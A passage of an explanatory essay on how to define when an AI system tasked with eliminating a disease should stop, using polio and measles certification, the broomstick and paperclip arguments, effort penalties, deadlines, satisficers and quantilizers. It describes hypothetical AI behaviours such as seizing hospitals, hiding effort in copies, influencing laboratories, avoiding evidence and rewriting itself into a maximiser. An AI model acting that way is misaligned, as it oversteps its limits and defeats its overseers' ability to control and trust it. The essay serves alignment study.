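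Twelve months or three years without cases is weak evidence if nobody was looking, so the programmes also measure the quality of their surveillance. For polio, they use the fact that children sometimes develop sudden limp paralysis for other reasons. Competent surveillance should find those cases too, so a district that reports no paralysis at all has probably stopped looking. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) reports that the standard is to find more than one case of paralysis per 100,000 people under 15 each year. Staff must investigate at least 80% of the cases, start within 48 hours of hearing of them, and collect two stool samples within 14 days of the paralysis. If 400,000 people in P are under 15, surveillance has to find more than four paralysed children a year, even when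 none of them has polio.

A designer could copy this for D. The criterion would require that doctors had tested a minimum number of people with D-like symptoms and found that they had something else. An AI system could then no longer finish early by searching less for cases, as health services in effect did with leprosy. It might instead test people who obviously didn't have D, so the criterion would also have to specify who counts as a suspected case and require tests in every district.

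False alarms can also prevent the system from finishing if each one restarts the waiting period. Suppose doctors in P test 1,000 suspected cases a year with a test that wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand. Even if D has gone, the chance of three years without a positive result is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, so the system may never finish. Requiring a positive result from a second, independent test that is equally accurate would cut the risk of a false alarm over the three years to about 0.3%, so the criterion should count only confirmed cases.

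The waits in the table are minimums, and the actual waits have often been much longer. The last case of wild type 3 polio occurred in 2012, and the certification commission declared the virus eradicated seven years later, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global eradication of wild polio virus type 3 declared*. For type 2, the interval was 16 years. But the commission now thinks three years may sometimes be longer than necessary. It recommends a "flexible" approach because genetic analysis and sewage testing can provide the same confidence sooner, according to GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria*.

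The rule could require a 95% probability that the virus has gone, instead of a fixed wait of 36 months. This would be closer to what people want to know but harder to check, because the probability depends on the choice of model. An AI system that could stop as soon as a model gave 95% would have a reason to prefer an optimistic model. It would be safer to set a fixed minimum wait and let an outside body shorten it.

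### Estimating whether silence means absence

Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, calculated how the chance that polio is still spreading silently falls with time since the last case of paralysis. They simulated the virus spreading at random through 200,000 people who all mixed with each other, and assumed that doctors would notice every paralysed patient. After two years without a case, the chance of silent spread could still be as high as 38%. It took more than three years without a case to be 95% certain that the virus had gone. After five years, the chance of silent spread was between 0.1% and 1%.

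Officials applying the three-year rule need to know how likely it is that poliovirus is still spreading after a long period without a case. In 2017, Vallejo and colleagues reported a 22% chance of at least three years between successive polio cases in a population of 10,000. That sounds like a serious objection to the rule, but *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, 2018) points out that it is the probability of a long period without a case if the virus is still spreading. Kalkowska and her co-authors also rebuilt the model and ran it 100,000 times instead of 1,000. They estimated the probability Vallejo and colleagues had calculated at 5–6%, compared with the earlier 13–14% on the same assumptions.

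Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the one question into the other. Suppose that on the day the last known patient in P recovers, there is an even chance that D is still spreading. If it is, doctors will detect 0.1 cases a month on average, or about one every ten months. This would happen, for example, if 20 people a month caught D and one in 200 of them became ill enough to notice. If the detected cases occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in $t$ months is $e^{-0.1t}$. If D has gone, the chance of seeing none is 1. So

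$$P(\text{still spreading} \mid \text{no cases in } t \text{ months}) = \frac{0.5\,e^{-0.1t}}{0.5\,e^{-0.1t} + 0.5} = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1t}}.$$

The confidence that D has gone is 1 minus this. To find the wait for a given confidence $c$, with $\lambda$ detected cases a month in place of 0.1, one rearranges to get

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

For 95% confidence, $c/(1-c)$ is 19. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, and dividing that by 0.1 gives 29 months. The table shows the wait in months for other levels of confidence and for weaker surveillance.

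| Detected cases a month if D is still spreading | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 92 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 294 | 460 | 691 |

Halving the share of cases that doctors detect doubles the wait needed to be confident that the disease is gone. If doctors detect no cases, waiting can't provide that confidence. At the best level of surveillance, raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes another 23 months, and so does raising it from 99.9% to 99.99%. This matters if the system gains something from being ever more certain.

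The starting odds also affect the wait, but less. Someone who began 90% sure that D was still spreading would need 51 months to become 95% sure that it had gone. The designer should therefore fix the starting odds in advance, or the system could shorten its wait by starting with a higher probability that D had gone.

The steady rate is the least realistic assumption. An infection close to dying out may disappear during the wait, in which case confidence should rise faster than the formula allows. But a treatment can also make infections harder to see. Eichner and Dietz note that vaccination reduces the number of infections and so lengthens the gaps between polio cases, which makes a case-free period harder to interpret. In Israel in 2013, type 1 polio spread without paralysing anyone, because nearly everyone had received a vaccine that prevents paralysis but does not always prevent transmission.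 Officials found the virus in sewage. If the system's drug for D relieved symptoms but left patients infectious, cases would stop appearing in P while D continued to spread.

### Pockets that nobody sees into

Detection also varies from place to place, so using an average rate can be misleading. Suppose that, if D is still spreading, there is a 90% chance that it is somewhere with good clinics, where doctors would detect 0.1 cases a month, and a 10% chance that it survives only in a remote valley, where they would detect 0.01. After 46 months without a case, confidence that D has gone is 93%, not 99%. Reaching 99% would take about 229 months, or 19 years. Nearly all of that time is needed to rule out the valley, so opening a clinic there would be far quicker.

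Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, modeled this problem in a population of one million, the same as P. Nine-tenths of the people were well vaccinated, and surveillance found 95% of the polio cases among them. The other 100,000 were less well vaccinated, and the researchers varied how many of their cases surveillance found and how much they mixed with everyone else. With a fair amount of mixing, poor surveillance among the 100,000 made little difference, because the virus kept spreading to the larger group, where doctors would notice it. When the 100,000 were completely isolated and surveillance found only one in ten of their cases, it took almost six years to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone.

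Halving the isolated group to 50,000 lengthened the wait to about nine years, while increasing it to 500,000 shortened the wait to a little over two. A larger group produces more cases, so somebody notices sooner. Very small groups are not much of a problem, because the virus runs out of people to infect. In 10,000 simulations of a closed population of 1,000, it never lasted longer than 16 months. The worst size was around 20,000 people, which is large enough to sustain the virus for years and small enough for it to go unnoticed.

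For D, the criterion therefore has to require good surveillance in each community of a few tens of thousands, particularly the isolated ones, rather than just on average across P. Combining different kinds of evidence may also help. Koopman, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics affecting the risk of silent circulation*, found that neither paralysis data nor sewage data alone could show whether a population had become prone to prolonged silent spread, but that analyzing them together might.

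Nigeria is the best real test of such estimates. In July 2014 it recorded what looked like its last case of wild polio. As of October 2015, *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* estimated a 91% chance that the virus was gone from Kano, where that case occurred. Another model, which Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues describe, gave a 93% chance that Africa would be free of wild polio if no case appeared by the end of 2015. In July 2016 the virus turned up in Borno, a state where conflict had kept out vaccinators and surveillance teams. It probably descended from a strain last seen there in 2013.

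An event with a 7% chance can still happen, so one surprise doesn't refute a 93% estimate. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* presents a more recent model that allows for differences in surveillance between local areas. It gives 85% for the same period, with a range of 77% to 90%, and 98% for 2020, when officials declared Africa free of wild polio. These figures look more sensible, although the modellers already knew the outcome of both periods.

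The three-year rule worked in Nigeria, where the virus reappeared after only two years. It would have failed in Sudan and Chad, where surveillance had gaps and type 3 polio resurfaced in 2004 after seven calendar years without a reported case. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* finds that modellers generally agree on three years as long as surveillance is good, so good surveillance matters at least as much as the number of years.

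How confident a designer should be before stopping treatment depends on the harm of continuing and the harm of stopping too early. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues argue that health services should certify sooner and accept more risk if they are sure they could contain a fresh outbreak, because every extra year of vaccination costs money. The live polio vaccine also paralyses a few people. If the treatment for D has serious side effects, a designer might reasonably settle for 95% confidence. If D kills quickly and the health service would need months to restart treatment, it might be worth continuing for extra years to reach 99.9%.

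### How diseases come back

A correct declaration of elimination can later stop being true. In 2016, the Americas became the first region to eliminate measles. Venezuela lost its elimination status in 2018 and Brazil lost its in 2019. Both countries regained it, and the region regained its own in 2024. In October 2024, an outbreak began in New Brunswick, Canada, then spread across the country and infected more than 5,000 people. On 10 November 2025, PAHO (2025) announced that the same strain had circulated in Canada for at least 12 months, so Canada and the region lost their elimination status.

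The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status on 17 November 2026, for the same reason, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). The United States had held its status for 26 years, as PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026) reports. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said the same day that Canada had stopped the outbreak that had caused it to lose its status, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

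An AI system with the achievement goal "eliminate measles in the United States" would have finished in 2000, and nothing that happened in 2026 would change that. PAHO instead treats elimination as a maintenance goal with a periodic inspection. Barbosa said elimination is "not a trophy that is won once and placed on a shelf", according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026).

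A treatment can bring back the disease it was meant to end, as happened with polio. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus. Where many people lack immunity, this virus can spread for long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. The certification commission declared wild type 2 polio eradicated in 2015, and more than 150 countries stopped using the type 2 oral vaccine the following spring. Yet *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Sadigh, Akbar and colleagues, 2022) records 308 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived type 2 virus in Afghanistan alone in 2020. A criterion covering only the wild type 2 virus would have counted as met throughout. For D, the criterion should cover every form of the cause that can make people ill, including any that the system's own treatment produces.

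Laboratories are another source. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues count two episodes of infection with wild type 2 poliovirus after the last natural case in 1999, and investigators traced both to laboratory strains. Smallpox killed a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, in 1978, the year after the last natural case, and the virus came from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Stored samples are hard to track down because their owners may not know what they have. *Can post-eradication laboratory containment of wild polioviruses be achieved?* lists patients' specimens and sewage samples among the materials that can contain wild poliovirus. The commission wants countries to keep checking, although GPEI's *Key GCC recommendations concerning poliovirus containment* (2025) now advises them to survey a prioritised list of facilities each year instead of all of them. An AI system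 that researches D will accumulate its own samples, and the criterion should require it to destroy them or hand them over before it finishes.

### A clause for reopening the task

If D may return, the designer could add a clause under which the finished task starts again. For example:

> If the reference laboratory confirms that someone caught D inside P, the health authority decides within 14 days whether to reopen the task. If the authority reopens it, the system may use only the means and budget that the original order allowed. The task closes again after 36 more months without a confirmed local case. The health service keeps testing at the agreed level for ten years after the first completion, and then this clause lapses.

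Choosing what should reopen the task takes judgement. PAHO withdraws a country's measles elimination status only when a single strain has spread there for 12 months, so a country can have many imported cases and keep its status. This rule avoids reacting to every sick traveller, but it is slow. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the start of the American outbreak to 20 January 2025, and the decision came 22 months later. That delay is acceptable for a label, because doctors don't wait for PAHO before treating measles, but it would be far too long for a system that did nothing until the task reopened. The example therefore reopens the task after a single confirmed local case, even though this causes more false starts.

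The clause gives the decision to the health authority because the system has an interest in the answer. If reopening the task counts against the system, it benefits when nobody finds new cases, but if reopening brings it more resources, it benefits from finding some. At PAHO, a commission of independent experts examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the director then decides.

A reopened task also needs a standard for completion. A country that has lost its measles elimination status must show 12 months without endemic transmission, as it did the first time, and must also submit a plan for correcting what went wrong. Brazil took about five years to regain its status. Without a rule like this, a reopened task might have no end, or the system might declare success as soon as the new patients recovered.

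Somebody also has to keep watching for the disease, or nothing will ever trigger the clause. Countries that have eliminated measles must keep submitting annual reports, according to History of Vaccines' *How regions earn and keep their measles free status*. Interest and funding tend to fade once a disease seems to be gone. By 2018 the polio programme was cutting back some of its surveillance, before it had certified the end of types 1 and 3.

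Without its last sentence, the reopening clause would mean, in temporal logic, "always, if a local case appears, 36 clear months follow at some later time". No finite record can confirm this, because it must always hold. The designer replaced a permanent goal with a waiting period so that the task could end. The reopening clause brings back an open-ended duty, though only to watch and respond. The ten-year limit makes that duty finite, but a case in the eleventh year would not reopen the task. If D can take 20 years to appear after infection, as leprosy can, the clause would expire before some people who already carried D at completion fell ill.

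## Why a goal with a ceiling can still reward endless effort

A clause for reopening the task matters only if the system stops in the first place. A maximiser whose utility can't go above 1 may still keep working, because it ranks plans by expected utility, and a little more work can nearly always make success a little more likely.

### The cauldron argument

Yudkowsky's enchanted broomstick comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Arbital gives the broomstick a goal that looks thoroughly limited:

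$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full before 1pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The goal concerns a single cauldron and has a time limit, and a few buckets of water are enough for the top score. A maximiser with this goal would still flood the workshop, for the following reasons:

1. Because the only scores are 1 and 0, the expected utility of a plan is just the probability that the cauldron will be full.
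2. The broomstick pours until the cauldron looks full, but it can't be certain that it is. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory may be corrupted. Suppose it puts the probability at 99%.
3. In some of the cases where it is wrong, another bucket would help. Pouring one raises the probability to, say, 99.01%.
4. The utility function doesn't mention effort, water or wet floors, so the bucket costs nothing by the broomstick's standard. Since 0.9901 is more than 0.99, it pours.
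5. The same reasoning applies at 99.01%, and at every higher figure short of 100%.

The result is a series of increasingly laborious plans, each better than the one before:

$$EU(\pi_1) < EU(\pi_2) < EU(\pi_3) < \dots < 1$$

The broomstick therefore works as hard as it can for as long as pouring might help.

The second step relies on Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim about the world. The rule matters because no evidence can change a probability of exactly 1 under Bayes' rule, so a system that was completely certain D was gone would remain certain even if new cases appeared.

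The third step holds even if more water might tip the cauldron over, because the broomstick could stand guard or build a second broomstick instead. Arbital's *Mild optimization* states more generally that an agent will use all the energy it can get if it can always improve its prospects slightly by using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy.

The argument has three premises, and a designer can try to deny any of them.

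| Premise | Remedy that denies it |
|---|---|
| The agent is a maximiser, so it takes every improvement, however small | A rule that accepts any plan with, for example, a 95% chance of success |
| Effort is free | A price on effort in the utility function |
| The probability of success stays below 1, and some action can always raise it | A deadline after which no action can affect the score |

Telling the system to save effort whenever two plans are equally good doesn't help, because the more laborious plan is nearly always very slightly better. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have a similar flaw. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and it takes priority over the others. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with observing that the other laws would never matter,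 since there is always some tiny chance that someone could come to harm.

Soares gives a fuller diagnosis in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from his time as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One fault is that the utility function omits nearly everything Mickey cares about, so Soares suggests adding penalties of −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. With the flood penalty, a bucket that adds 0.0001 to the chance of success is worth pouring only if it adds less than 0.00001 to the chance of a flood. The other fault is that the broomstick maximises expected utility, which makes a bounded goal open-ended. Adding penalties reduces the harm from this maximising, but only for the kinds of damage that someone remembered to list.

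### Bostrom's 32 paperclips

Bostrom had already made a version of the argument in 2012, in the footnote about an agent asked for 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each round of tests would be worth much less than the last, but the agent would continue, and acquire more resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

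The agent gains from testing a paperclip only because it can correct any fault it finds. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that, in the usual formal models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that D survives somewhere in P, and that another round of testing would find it half the time. If the system could then treat everyone it found, the round would raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.5%. If it had no means of treating them, testing would leave the chance at 99%, and a maximiser would have no reason to test.

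A designer could therefore end the checking by taking away the system's means of treatment when it reports success, and have someone else run any later tests. But the system would then have a reason to delay reporting success.

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips. According to a summary from IEET, a technology and ethics think tank, the agent keeps making paperclips in case it has fallen short. Bostrom argues that asking for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, would not help because the agent could still doubt that it had landed in the range.

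The wording of the goal does affect what the extra effort goes into. If the goal is "at least a million" paperclips, the agent can make extras in case it has miscounted. If it is "exactly 32", an extra one might spoil the result, so the agent puts its effort into counting. Similarly, a system told to bring D below 100 cases would have a reason to go well below 100 as a margin for error, which most people would welcome. If the target is zero, no margin is possible, and the system can only keep searching P for cases and guarding it against new infections.

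### What another month is worth

Some numbers for D show how the reward shrinks without ever running out. Suppose the last known patient has recovered, and the system can go on searching P for hidden infections and treating them. After $x$ months of this extra work, let the chance that D has gone be

$$p(x) = 1 - 0.5\,e^{-0.1x}.$$

Unlike the waiting periods for declaring a disease gone, when people only watch for cases, these months of work change the chance itself.

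| Months of extra work | Chance of success | Gain from one more month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.8 |
| 12 | 84.9% | 1.4 |
| 24 | 95.5% | 0.43 |
| 60 | 99.88% | 0.012 |
| 120 | 99.9997% | 0.00003 |

The rate of gain is $0.05\,e^{-0.1x}$, which is above zero for every $x$. A maximiser that counts only success would therefore still be working after ten years. By then, it might ask a million people for another blood sample to raise the chance of success by about three in ten million.

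### Charging for effort

Bostrom's footnote applies only if the agent has "no relevant cost", and the simplest remedy is to add one. Let each month of work reduce utility by a price $c$. The system then chooses $x$ to maximise

$$1 - 0.5\,e^{-0.1x} - cx.$$

It should stop when another month would gain no more than it costs, that is, when $0.05\,e^{-0.1x} = c$. Rearranging gives the best stopping point:

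$$x^* = \frac{\ln(0.05/c)}{0.1}$$

The chance of failure at that point is $0.5\,e^{-0.1x^*}$, which simplifies to $10c$.

| Price per month | Months before stopping | Chance of failure at the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 62 | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 85 | 0.01% |

Each tenfold cut in the penalty on effort adds 23 months of extra work. If the penalty is 0.05 or more, the system would not start the extra work.

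People can also discuss the price. If a month's work costs $1 million, including the burden on everyone who has to be tested, and the health authority values success at $1 billion, the price is 0.001. The system would spend about $39 million and leave a 1% chance that D survives. Someone who thinks 1% is too high has to argue either that success is worth more or that the work costs less.

The system now stops, even though it is still a maximiser and still uncertain. But the designer has to set the right penalty for continued work before the work begins, when nobody knows how hard it will be. If D is ten times harder to find than expected, so that 0.01 replaces 0.1 in the exponent, a penalty of 0.001 keeps the system working for 161 months, or more than 13 years. That is longer than the designer expected, and the system stops with a 10% chance of failure instead of the intended 1%.

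A price that follows actual costs would adjust to some surprises, but the system may be able to lower those costs. Bostrom argues that better technology would lower an advanced agent's cost of acquiring resources, so the agent could keep expanding indefinitely even if each addition was worth very little. This applies even to an agent that cares only about a small region of space, because it could use outside resources to plan better and defend the region better. In the example of D, the gain from another month shrinks by about 9.5% each month. If the price starts below the gain and falls faster than that, the gain always exceeds the price and the system never stops.

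Giving less weight to the future doesn't necessarily help either. Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts later benefits at a steady rate also discounts later downsides, so the comparison between them stays the same.

The most serious weakness is that some effort can go uncounted. Suppose the system runs nine copies of itself and only the original's time is penalized. Each counted month then contains ten months of work. With a penalty of 0.001, the system stops after 6.2 counted months, having done 62 months of work, the same amount as if all ten had been counted at a penalty of 0.0001. If it builds a machine that runs by itself forever, only the construction counts as effort. Arbital notes that a person who is clever and lazy enough might build an AI to do a job because that takes less effort than doing it. The designer therefore has to penalize the effort of whatever the system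 builds as well as the system's own.

It is not obvious which work to count as the system's. A nurse who tests patients at the system's request is working for it. If that work doesn't count, the system has a reason to hand everything to the health service. If every test by every nurse in P counts, the total includes work that would have happened anyway. The fair measure is the extra work the system causes, which requires estimating what the nurses would have done without it. If the system makes that estimate, it has an incentive to estimate high, because that reduces the work counted against it.

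### Deadlines

A deadline ends the effort in a different way. If the goal is that nobody in P carries D at noon on 1 January 2030, nothing the system does after that can change whether it succeeded. It may still be uncertain whether it did, but more checking has no value because it can no longer correct a mistake.

This works only if the score depends on the state of P at noon. If it depends on a laboratory report due in March, the system has a reason to influence the laboratory until March. It is safer to base the score on the facts in January and have other people establish those facts, even if that takes them years.

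A goal of doing something "as soon as possible" sets no deadline after which further effort is useless. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that it has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. This seems right for the time before the delivery. Afterwards, the agent may still doubt that it delivered the milk, and it is never too late to fix a failed delivery.

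Even with a fixed deadline, the system has reason to work as hard as it can until then. In the example, if the deadline is 24 months away and work proceeds at the ordinary pace, the chance of success is 95.5%. Doubling the staff would raise it to 99.6%, and tripling the staff would raise it further. If the goal doesn't penalise effort, a maximiser will therefore take on every laboratory and nurse it can get. The deadline limits only how long the work lasts, so the designer also needs to add a penalty for effort.

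The goal also ignores whatever happens after its deadline. Arbital notes that nothing in the broomstick's instructions prevents it from destroying the world after 1pm. It would have no motive to do so, but its indifference to the afternoon affects what it does in the morning. A system whose goal covers P only until noon on 1 January would spend the next ten years' health budget in December if this slightly improved its chances. It would also choose a drug that clears D quickly but damages the liver years later over a slower, safe one. It might even leave machines testing and treating people after the deadline, since switching them off takes effort and brings no reward.

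With a later deadline, more of this damage would fall within the period that matters, but only if the utility function counts the damage. The system would also have longer to work. If the deadline instead repeats every year, the system has a reason not to exhaust the budget or turn people against it in the first year, because it must keep D out of P in later years too. But it then has a maintenance goal, without the natural end that the deadline was meant to provide.

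### Whether small gains lead to drastic acts

Someone could accept the whole cauldron argument, and so expect a system to pour one bucket too many, but still doubt that it would do something as extreme as seizing a region's hospitals for an extra 0.01% chance of success.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. He considers an agent that can either stay where it is or take a gamble that could lead to more power or a bad outcome. If the extra power improves the agent's options in every direction, any maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will take the gamble, provided the risk is small enough.

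The important question is how small. Let $s$ be the agent's expected utility if it stays put, $g$ its expected utility if the gamble succeeds, and $f$ its utility if the gamble fails. The agent takes the gamble when the risk of failure is below

$$\frac{g - s}{g - f}.$$

Suppose control of every hospital in P would raise the chance of curing D to 99.99%, and the attempt itself costs nothing.

| Situation | $s$ | $g$ | $f$ | Highest risk the system would accept |
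|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work has just begun, and a failed attempt would ruin it | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0 | 50% |
| D has probably gone, but a failed attempt would bring it back | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.09% |
| D has probably gone, and a failed attempt would only end the search | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 47% |

The first two rows support the sceptic. A system that has nearly reached its ceiling has little to gain, so it should avoid any gamble that could undo its success. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had very large drawbacks. A system that has nearly finished its task seems to meet the first condition.

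The third row is less comforting because the system has little to lose as well as little to gain, so it would accept almost even odds of failure. People who caught it trying to take over the hospitals would probably switch it off, but they wouldn't infect anyone with D. A satiable goal makes a system cautious only about losing what it has achieved, so the threat of shutdown hardly deters it if its achievement would survive the shutdown.

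A system's other values may also restrain it, as in Thorstad's example of people who want money but don't rob banks. Thorstad argues that to show an agent will go to catastrophic lengths, one must show either that it gives very little weight to the harm or that it values its goal so highly that the progress within its reach would outweigh the harm. The ceiling makes the second condition much less likely. A system with a 99.9% chance of success can gain at most 0.001 more, so even a small penalty of 0.01 for taking a hospital without permission would rule the act out. If the goal were to prevent as many cases as possible over all time, the potential gain could outweigh almost any penalty.

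The penalty has to exist, though. Soares quotes a warning from Russell that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about. Even a gain of one in a million can justify a drastic act if nothing in the system's objective counts against it. Thorstad's case against catastrophe is compatible with Yudkowsky's broomstick, because it is about agents that have other values and the broomstick has none. Thorstad and Yudkowsky disagree about which of these future AI systems will resemble.

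Thorstad also holds that a danger should worry people only if it has no easy fix. A penalty on effort is easy to write down, and in theory it stops the broomstick. Counting all the effort is much harder, especially when the system can build other systems or persuade others to do the work.

Practical limits may prevent drastic acts for now. Soares describes the broomstick's program as "sorta-argmax", since no real system has time to evaluate every possible action and the program only has to find one with a relatively high score. It may never consider the hospitals. Even if it does, a difference between 99.9% and 99.99% is unlikely to affect its choice if its estimates are accurate only to the nearest percentage point. But better systems will search more plans and make finer estimates. A designer could see an imprecise system stop in every test, then give the same criterion to a more accurate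 successor that continues in pursuit of another 0.01%.

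## Decision rules that accept a good enough plan

A maximiser pursues another 0.01% because its rule always favours the plan with the higher expected utility. A designer can keep the goal but change the rule. The oldest alternative is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon wrote about in 1956. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Simon's satisficer as an agent that selects the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. For D, the rule might be "accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of curing D".

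### What the 95% rule leaves open

Suppose the last known patient in P has recovered, and the system is considering three plans:

| Plan | What it involves | Chance that D is gone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 more months of searching P for hidden infections | 95.5% |
| B | 39 more months of the same | 99% |
| C | Seizing every hospital and laboratory in the region, and confining people to their homes until they have passed repeated tests | 99.9999% |

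A maximiser that counts only success has to choose C, while a satisficer may choose any of the three plans. The satisficer's rule is an improvement because it lets the system stop after plan A, but nothing in the rule counts against C. Arbital makes the same point with the example of an AI told to paint a car pink, where a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes a threshold of 0.95.

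The system's behaviour then depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Simon's satisficer takes the first one it finds, so it would settle on A if it drafted modest plans first and on C if it drafted drastic plans first. Arbital warns that many steps inside a system involve picking from a ranked list, where taking the top entry is as easy as taking a random acceptable one.

A tie-break such as "choose the fastest acceptable plan" would make the system a maximiser of speed, which Russell's example of the tumours shows can be dangerous. "Choose the cheapest acceptable plan" has a similar fault, because it would favour a plan that skips the safety trials and only just reaches 95%.

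A threshold on the average number of patients cured can accept a plan that will probably cure nobody. If the rule requires an average of at least 100, a plan with a 1% chance of curing 10,000 patients and a 99% chance of curing nobody passes. Capping the utility at 100 patients fixes this, because the plan's average utility is then only 1. The 95% rule doesn't have this problem, since D is either gone or not.

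A designer might also want the chance of success to stay above 95% after the system has acted, but this gives the system a reason to avoid evidence. A commenter on the post by Armstrong discussed below suggests that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, so that its estimate could never fall. The system in P might refuse further blood tests for the same reason, so people rather than the system need to control the tests that decide whether D has gone.

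### How a satisficer can turn into a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program may not remain one. For any utility function $U$,

$$E(U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ acts}) \ge E(U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ acts}).$$

This holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers. Otherwise, if a satisficer has an acceptable plan, it is also acceptable for it to turn itself into a maximiser and leave the work to that. This may also be easier, because planning a campaign for a million people is complicated and "take the plan with the highest score" is a short instruction.

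The argument shows only that the change is permitted. As commenters pointed out, a satisficer whose prospects already exceed the threshold doesn't need to change. But one commenter, BruceyB, described a game show in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its threshold. The same could happen with D. Suppose a drug trial has an even chance of succeeding. If it fails, the best remaining plan has a 92% chance of curing D. If it succeeds, the system will find a plan with a 95% chance, but would find one with a 99% chance if it kept looking.

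A satisficer would stop at the 95% plan. Before the trial, its chance of curing D is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.935,$$

which is too low. A maximiser would keep looking, so its chance is

$$0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.955.$$

Staying a satisficer fails the test, and becoming a maximiser passes it.

The system could avoid rewriting itself by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including the instruction to keep looking if the trial succeeds, but then it would already be doing what a maximiser does. Another commenter objected that satisficing belongs in the utility function, which should stop rising once the agent has enough. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function, like the broomstick.

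Arbital calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of deciding, and reflectively stable if it would also refuse to replace it with another. Someone who is happy to stay on a diet but equally happy to drop it is consistent without being stable. Arbital says the same of satisficers, since they will readily build another satisficer but may just as readily build a maximiser. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) says that satisficers aren't even consistent, because in some situations they would prefer to change how they decide. The difference hardly matters to a designer, who needs the system to keep to its rule.

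Banning self-modification would not be enough, because a satisficer could still build a separate maximiser. Arbital concludes that a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if fixed, known algorithms carry out every step and the system builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. A system that researches D would have to write software and train models to design drugs, so it could not meet that condition.

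### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that makes drastic plans unlikely instead of merely optional. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. It starts from an ordinary range of plans, with a probability for each. These might be the plans that competent health officials would propose for D, weighted by how likely they are to propose them.
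2. It estimates the expected utility of each plan and ranks the plans.
3. It keeps the best fraction $q$, measured by probability. With $q = 0.1$, it keeps the plans that make up the top tenth of what officials would propose.
4. It picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as before.

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ in the ordinary range. Step 4 has to scale up the probabilities of the remaining plans so that they add up to 1, which means dividing each by $q$. No plan's probability can therefore rise by more than that factor:

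$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that plan $a$ would do, where harm is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all plans gives Taylor's bound:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of picking from the ordinary range. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would be disastrous. With $q = 0.1$, the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000, and it is that high only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top tenth. The bound weakens as $q$ falls:

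| $q$ | Where the system picks from | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole ordinary range | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | The best tenth | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | The best hundredth | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | The best ten-thousandth | Certain |

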